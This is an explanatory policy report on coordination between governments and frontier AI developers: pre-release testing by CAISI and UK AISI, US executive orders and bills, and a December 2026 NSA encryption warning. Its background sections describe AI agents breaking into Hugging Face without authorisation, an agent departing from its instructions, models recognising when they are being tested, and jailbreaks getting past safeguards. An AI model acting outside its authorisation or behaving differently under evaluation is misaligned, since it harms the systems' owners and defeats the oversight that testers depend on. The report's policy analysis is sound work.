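# How governments and frontier AI developers could coordinate on catastrophic risks, and what nuclear and financial oversight suggest

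## Background: who has to coordinate, and on what

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. Each of these general-purpose models can write software, answer scientific questions and, with suitable tools, work as an agent, taking actions on computers with little human supervision. Few companies can afford to train one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that this cost had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The report's definitions are a reasonable starting point because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it.

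Governments have many reasons to take an interest in these companies, including jobs and copyright. Catastrophic risk is a narrower concern, defined here as the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. This definition has no numerical threshold for casualties or economic damage, but statutes set their own.

### Cyberattack, weapons and loss of control

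Cyberattack is the danger with the most evidence behind it. An attacker picks a target, finds a flaw in its software, writes code to exploit the flaw and then steals data or disables the system. AI models can now help with several of these steps. In a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish. That now looks out of date, because The Straits Times reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke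 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation in July 2026.

The worry with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give a novice skills that normally take years in a laboratory to learn. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It is harder to establish whether such knowledge brings anyone closer to a weapon. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, usually on harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but a later one from Anthropic found that the model helped substantially. Some experts still think that the need for equipment and regulated materials, along with the difficulty of the procedures, would stop most novices. But several developers could not rule out the danger,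 so they released models in 2025 with extra protections.

Loss of control is the least settled of these dangers, and even its definition varies. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it more broadly, so that it covers any case where people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Only the Panel's definition would cover a case in which people lost control for an afternoon and then recovered it.

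The two bodies agree that loss of control would require an AI system with the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them against human intentions, and surroundings that give it the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier assessment and co-chairs the Panel, so their agreement is not quite independent confirmation. He said that all three conditions were present in the Hugging Face breach. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. Experts in general disagree widely. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch them in time.

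Who sees the first evidence depends on which of these dangers is involved. A planned cyberattack or weapons plot has a human enemy behind it, and an intelligence service may know of him before any developer does. When an agent departs from its instructions, there may be no enemy to watch, and the earliest sign is probably in the developer's own records of what the agent did.

### What each side has and the other lacks

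Developers usually see a model's behaviour first. They know which data went into it, what safety problems came up during training and how it performed on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property or keeping the model secure. They also use models internally that are more capable than any the public can buy.

A few public bodies deal with these developers. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, examines unreleased models for dangerous capabilities and works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but this report uses CAISI throughout. UK AISI,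 the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

AI companies decide what outside testers can see. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026 by three specialists, two of them former US government AI officials, reported that companies granted access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. It also reported that the people able to test such models properly had increasingly gone to work in the private sector. Money is part of the explanation. According to the ABC News report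 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is a small fraction of what it costs to train one leading model.

Developers, however, do not know everything important about their own products. They often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Pre-release test results are a poor guide to what happens after release, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Developers are also not always the first to learn about problems. El Cronista's *UN* reported that experts at a conference alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2026 pointed to security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system that independent researchers, not the technology companies, had discovered.

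Governments have information and powers that developers do not have. Data on biological and chemical threats is often classified, particularly where it concerns what other states are doing with AI. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help a weapons programme therefore has to guess at some of what such a programme still lacks. Researchers who test this realistically also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Governments run the emergency services and can issue binding orders. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. Those restrictions followed a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, and it is unknown whether officials would act as firmly in response to a safety test.

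Governments and AI developers would each struggle to manage catastrophic risks alone. A developer can hold back its own model, but it has no authority over its rivals, and it may lose customers to them if it delays a release for more testing. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product. A government could legislate by itself, but major laws take years while the best models improve from month to month, and officials without access to the models would have to guess where the danger lay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no state or company could manage the risks alone. Both have an interest in how their companies are regulated, but the reasons given here do not depend on their testimony.

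### Sharing information, responding to emergencies, setting thresholds

Coordination involves three tasks. The first is sharing information, which means that whoever learns of a danger tells whoever can act on it, early enough to matter. In the intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025, for example, the developer could see what the attacker asked its models to do, while an intelligence service might have known who the attacker was and what else he had tried. Each would have understood the case better with the other's information. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists stress a complication that ordinary business regulators seldom face, which is that the results of testing a frontier model may themselves be valuable to a hostile state. A body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies.

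Responding to an emergency means acting together while harm is under way or imminent. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's network and starts shutting down equipment. The developer can cut the agent off from the computers it runs on. Public authorities have to warn other hospitals, find room for patients and check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download, so more of the response falls to the authorities.

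Setting shared thresholds means agreeing in advance where the danger begins. A threshold becomes a trigger when crossing it obliges someone to take a stated action. With a shared trigger, the same finding would have the same consequence at every company. At present, each developer sets its own thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI treated new models as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, Anthropic released a model under its "AI Safety Level 3", and a Google DeepMind model set off an early warning for a "Critical Capability Level". These labels don't show which model was the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define their thresholds and what follows when a model reaches one.

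### Who can compel whom

Governments and companies can carry out these tasks under several kinds of legal arrangement, which differ mainly in who can force whom to do what.

Under a voluntary agreement, nobody can force a company to take part or to stay. CAISI's testing rests on such agreements, as does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. A voluntary arrangement may still contain a binding promise, but that promise may not bind the company. A non-disclosure agreement, for example, requires the tester to keep information secret but does not require the company to hand over its next model. Voluntary agreements can be made quickly because they need no legislature, and a company may speak more freely to people who cannot punish it.

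A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds and that makes and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body can compel its members, but how much this matters depends on whether a company can do business without joining. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Companies would join voluntarily at first, but taking part would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which would make it close to a licence.

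A statute lets a government compel any company within its jurisdiction, whether or not the company agreed. In a survey of American rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam contrasts the federal government, which has largely favoured voluntary measures, with several states that have legislated. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An incident here means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, nearly does so or acts outside its authorisation, though the statutes define the term more narrowly. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Bills that Congress has not passed would add federal audits, incident reports and means of shutting down dangerous AI systems. CAISI itself lacked a statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to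 give it one, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The United States is therefore awkwardly split between the states, which have imposed the binding duties on developers, and the federal government, which has the intelligence agencies.

A treaty binds states, and it reaches a company only when a member state passes or applies its own law. A state that does not join has no obligations under it. Bengio has called for institutions and treaties and compared the problem with that of nuclear weapons. AI might be easier than nuclear weapons in one respect, because few countries matter: about 65% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. An agreement between those two governments would cover most of the developers. The obstacle is their willingness to make one, and President Trump told the General Assembly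 in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating the technology.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Whether an arrangement works depends on more than its legal form. Reports required by statute can go unread, and people can share a warning in time under a voluntary agreement. Four questions help find the weak point in an arrangement, whether it concerns AI models, reactors or banks.

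Evaluators usually measure a proxy for the risk that concerns them. For example, to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, they test it on a harmless procedure and infer the answer from its performance. That inference may overstate or understate the risk, and it is less reliable if the model behaves differently when tested.

A duty to share information specifies who must tell whom, and by when. The duty applies in one direction, so California's requirement that developers report incidents does not entitle them to warnings from an intelligence service in return.

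Governments and developers have to agree on which measurements, test scores or findings of fact require action. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because further testing might show that the model was past the threshold, although its tests had not yet shown this. A rule that required proof would not have triggered those protections on the same results. The wording of a definition can matter as much. A trigger based on the Panel's definition of loss of control would apply during a brief episode, while one based on the definition of Bengio and colleagues might apply only when recovery was already in doubt.

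If a developer sees the reading and carries on, someone must be able to find out and have the power to stop it. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration had not said how it would monitor what companies do under the Accord. The question of who can compel action also applies to governments. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems during 2026, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

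## Government testing of AI models before release

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced the first agreements that let American officials examine frontier models before public release, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also outlines how the testing works.

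By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. If the count started with the first agreements, the centre was finishing about two a month. NIST did not break the total down by company or danger, so it is hard to tell how thorough the work was. A few days of automated questions and a long attempt to break into a test network might each count as one evaluation.

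### What a developer hands over and what it gets back

A test begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, usually before release, although the agreements also cover assessment afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed protections. The ordinary product refuses many dangerous requests, so an evaluator who asked it to write attack software might learn only that it refuses. Testing without the protections measures what the model is capable of doing for someone who stole it or bypassed them. To find out how dangerous the released product would be, evaluators would also have to try to bypass the protections on the version that customers will use.

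Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in CAISI's testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a government weapons specialist can use secret data to set the question and judge the answer without revealing either to the company.

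The same secrecy probably limits what the developer learns. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements", which implies that CAISI shares at least some of its findings. But NIST did not specify what a developer receives, how soon, or whether it includes the reasons for a worrying result. If CAISI found a weakness in the model's protections, it could presumably pass on the exact requests that got past them. If the worrying result concerned biological weapons, CAISI might be able to report only that the model did too well in some area of biology, and the developer would have to work out which answers to block.

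### The confidential framework for hacking tests

In June 2026 the White House began to build a second channel, led by the security agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two goals in the order: faster innovation and better security.

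Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

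The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model still under development meets the NSA's definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets. It can then also help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

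Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, although news reports have generally described them as a period before the model's launch. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners before releasing it more broadly, so that they could prepare for cyberattacks. Under the order's timetable, officials would see a model like Mythos before those partners did. However, the order sets no minimum period, so a company that offered two days' access would still be within its terms.

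The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities. The order's benchmark doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, which are still left to CAISI's agreements.

Very little else is public. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, so some of the companies that the government hoped to test had input on terms that outsiders could not read. The framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have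 to publish results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check what it involved.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the test questions became public, a developer might train a model on them, deliberately or not, which would make its score unreliable. A detailed account of models' hacking skills could also help an attacker decide which model to steal. These reasons do not apply to a list of the companies taking part or a statement of what officials may do with a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework, and the group's Tim Harper argues that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

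### What a bad result obliges anyone to do

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a power company's network without help. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the executive order requires anyone to act. NIST calls the improvements that follow from CAISI's tests voluntary, so the developer may fix the problem, delay the release or release the model unchanged. The capability thresholds that the developer set for itself might require more protections.

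Under the executive order, the testing provisions cannot be read as requiring a licence or permit to release a model. Even when a model crosses the threshold and the NSA designates it as covered, the developer still chooses whether to give access for testing and whether to act on the results. Officials also have no firm duty to share their assessments with developers, which they do "as appropriate". The confidential framework may contain further promises, but a company can avoid them by not joining.

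The government does have powers under other laws, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order. The most detailed account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, in Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users within hours. The two sides then negotiated in private. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

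The reason for the order is unclear. The senators wrote that the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's protections. Financial Express linked the restrictions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Both explanations could be true. If the senators are right, a technical finding did lead to a compulsory order, although their letter does not link that finding to a CAISI test.

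Even so, export controls are a poor tool for shutting down an unsafe model. No developer could have known beforehand which finding would lead to a shutdown. The controls also restrict only foreigners' access, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, every American could have kept using a model that officials thought unsafe. The senators supported action against real security risks, but argued that even justified interventions can do wider harm when the standards are opaque, and that customers might turn to Chinese models as more predictable. Using export controls this way also undermines testing, because a company that fears a sudden shutdown has less reason to voluntarily show officials a model's weaknesses.

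### The British comparison

UK AISI does similar work on a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It also relies on developers' cooperation. Altman said in September that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models became more capable.

The British institute has also published a kind of result that CAISI no longer publishes. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model, on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. A long sequence is more informative than separate puzzles because attackers have to use what they learn at one stage in the next. Evaluators can also count how many steps a model completes before it fails, and compare later models on the same test. The test is still a proxy, since a simulation may leave out the defenders who would notice an intruder in a real company.

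Each institute's access to new models may come to depend on the other's. Press coverage in September 2026 described a request that US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The United States has an interest in being the first government to learn what an American model can do. But if a developer kept to its release date, this order would leave less time for testing by UK AISI, which is the better funded of the two institutes.

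### CAISI's money, directors and independence

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over roughly that period, the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology official, told a House committee in July that the centre could use more resources. He wanted it to attract skilled testers from better-paid private jobs for limited "tours of duty". A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know how much it would require.

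CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after he had led it for only days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the Commerce Department did not explain why. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, then became acting director as well. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

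CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June, after administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to halt them while the government put the executive order into effect. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. The framework, which was part of implementing the order, was finished in August, but ABC News reported in November that the centre's research was still not being published.

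Officials disagreed about this. Some resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. OpenAI, whose models CAISI examines, defended the centre in talks with the administration and asked policymakers to give it more money and support. It may have done so because the likely alternative was testing run by national-security officials. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that companies might worry about such officials judging their models risky and delaying them.

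In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI six months earlier. In the latest account, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News and dated 8 November, two former government officials said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre remained formally part of the Commerce Department.

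Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings in deference to the technology industry. Supporters answer that officials closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the move was needed. This argument has some merit. No one is obliged to act on CAISI's findings, so the value of those findings depends on reaching someone who can. But CAISI was already close to people with authority at the Commerce Department, which had enough power in June to take two models offline worldwide.

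The critics may overestimate how much independence CAISI had to lose. The White House had already removed one director and stopped publication while the centre answered to the Commerce Department. Publishing findings would do more for the centre's independence than its place in the government, because outsiders could then compare a finding with what officials did about it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration works roughly this way. It crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

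### Bills for compulsory review

Congress could require developers to submit their models for testing instead of inviting them to. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed this in July 2026. His Secure AI Development Act would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported. A developer would have to register a frontier model and give the NSA its weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

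The 21 days would be a minimum, whereas the executive order's 30 days are a maximum. Handing over weights means that a spy who got into the NSA's systems could steal the model. A company that failed to submit its model would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At the lowest rate, that comes to about $36.5 million a year, which is small compared with a training bill of hundreds of millions. These fines would not apply to a company that submitted its model and got a bad result.

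In a later draft, Senate negotiators sought a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The mood in Congress seemed favourable in mid-September, when Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Two weeks later, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

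On 29 September Warner tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that he had introduced the bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), citing Warner's office, reported that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Because one objection was enough to block the request, its failure doesn't show how the Senate would have voted on the bill.

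It also does not show that Cruz opposes all federal rules. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were among the backers of a separate bipartisan bill, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Warner declined to support that bill as a first step because much of it concerned reports made after an incident. He wanted safety protocols in place beforehand and suggested British ones as a possible template. Some Republicans would rather let private companies compete before the government intervenes, and opponents of regulation argue that domestic restrictions would give China the advantage.

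A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead require frontier developers to submit to checks by independent organisations. Introduced on 23 July, it would also require them to write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents. It grew out of a larger draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft's most contested provision would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal law. Dario Amodei had called an earlier proposal for a ten-year override "too blunt", according to Biometric Update. A three-year override is easier to defend, but states would still give up duties that already bind developers in return for federal ones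 that Congress has yet to pass. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of his package could be combined in time for a House vote in December.

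## The December 2026 warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Testing before release examines what a model might do for its users, but these discoveries concerned systems that hospitals, banks and armies already relied on. The people running those systems needed to know about the discoveries even if no one ever released the model.

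### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of data, can read it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things it protects. A related technique, the digital signature, shows where something came from. A browser checks one to confirm that it has reached the real bank, and a hospital scanner may check one before accepting a software update. Someone who broke these methods could read patients' records or pass off harmful software as an update from the manufacturer.

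Much of this depends on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Quantum computers use the physics of particles to do some calculations far faster, but those publicly known today are too small and fragile to solve these problems. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses different problems, which mathematicians believe are hard for both kinds of machine. The US standards body NIST has issued two main standards of this type, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

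A spy can copy encrypted data now and read it once a quantum computer can decrypt it. American agencies warned of this in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). Better encryption cannot protect data that someone has already copied, which matters much more for a psychiatric diagnosis than for a bank card that expires in two years.

### From 16 November to 3 December

Anthropic had already used its models to look for weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026 it published improved attacks on a proposed post-quantum signature method and on a weakened version of a common encryption standard. Neither attack affected systems in use. Its next results concerned lattices and came from unreleased Claude models. Anthropic shared them with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident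 Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

Rumours began before publication. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming, though it would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website, and readers guessed that Anthropic had broken something important. Weis replied that CIRG was independent and that his post was not an announcement. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reported experts' complaints that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

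On Monday 30 November two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. Hours later Anthropic published four papers. One described a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. At the key sizes people use, the attack is far slower than other attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice behind both standards. The other three papers raised its confidence in a less efficient alternative. CIRG agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards, and advised organisations to keep moving to them because a quantum computer could break the older methods much more easily.

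The next day Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that he also asked why people like him had been left to reassure cryptocurrency owners.

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries. The agency told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also issued a more reassuring statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet infrastructure company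 Cloudflare, wrote on X that "we were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal".

By Thursday, Prince had responded to the warning by bringing Cloudflare's deadline for completing the move forward from 2029 to 2027, and he wanted most critical systems done by the end of the first quarter. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must meet existing deadlines "because of the new discovery", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Other experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

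### What officials confirmed and what others guessed

The three agencies confirmed in a joint statement, which the NSA published, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies or the affected systems, or say when they learned of the problem.

They also did not say whether they meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* linked the warning to those papers. However, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery, in an article Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. One unnamed official is weak evidence, but the NSA's advice fits his account. The agency told operators to adopt lattice-based standards at once, which would be strange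 if it were worried about weaknesses in lattices.

Guesses about which systems are affected centre on older encryption methods. When someone on X asked Prince what was vulnerable, he answered that they should assume anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. His guess deserves more weight than most because he had been in a briefing. But post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace those methods anyway, so he may only have been giving cautious advice. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster attack that works on ordinary computers, or that the NSA might be worried about the lattice result. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported both ideas as his interpretation. If the first were true, operators could not count on having the years it will take to build a large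 quantum computer.

The NSA's technical guidance does little to settle this. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But even before this guidance, the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems, and it did not say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested RSA with longer keys as a stopgap for equipment that operators cannot yet upgrade, which would be odd advice if the agency believed that someone could break RSA at any key length.

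### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA wrote in its own release that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the joint statement, the NSA and the other two agencies wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *‘Do not ignore this’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described officials' statements as conflicting.

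Strictly speaking, the two assessments can both be true, because a threat can be serious and still years away. The agencies also denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so an attack that would work tomorrow against a few unusual systems would be consistent with their wording. The assessments also differ slightly in scope: the NSA's "significant threat" combined the AI discoveries with quantum computing, while the joint statement dealt with the AI advances alone.

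The NSA signed both statements, so the difference probably reflects their audiences more than a dispute about the facts. Military and intelligence networks carry secrets that must last for decades, and foreign services have strong reason to record their traffic. A weakness that nobody can exploit until the 2030s therefore already matters for these networks. The joint statement was for a wider public that had been reading rumours for several days.

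### What a hospital or a bank could do with this

The agencies named healthcare and financial services among the sectors responsible for keeping their services secure, and promised to work more closely with companies in those sectors. But they gave no timetable, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* pointed out for financial firms.

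An operator would get more help from the NSA's guidance for military and intelligence networks. Its steps include listing every place where an organisation uses vulnerable encryption, requiring post-quantum methods in new purchases and planning to replace equipment that cannot be upgraded. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* added that operators should isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix immediately. A hospital could list its scanners, infusion pumps and record systems, and ask each manufacturer when an upgrade will be ready. A bank could write the new standards into its next contracts. Both should also make it easy to change methods again in case the new ones turn out to be weak. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats this ability as the real measure of readiness.

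All of this was good advice before December, but the hospital still can't tell how much to sacrifice for it now, such as whether to take a scanner off the network when patients need it. If the weakness lets someone read encrypted messages, the first job is to protect records travelling between sites, but devices that accept updates remotely are more urgent if it lets someone forge signatures. Paoletto cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches, so a hospital that neglected ordinary security by moving staff to replace its encryption could end up less safe.

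Cloudflare's chief executive had been briefed, and within a day he had brought the company's deadline forward by two years. A hospital manager reading the public statements had no comparable basis for choosing a date. Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Neither statement of 2 December changed those dates.

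### Disclosure when nobody can issue the repair

Security researchers customarily handle dangerous discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store records. She privately tells the program's maker, and they agree to delay publication for, say, three months. The company fixes the flaw and sends the update to its customers. She then publishes the flaw so that customers understand why they need the update and other researchers can look for similar mistakes. The delay keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while the company works, and the prospect of publication discourages the company from ignoring it.

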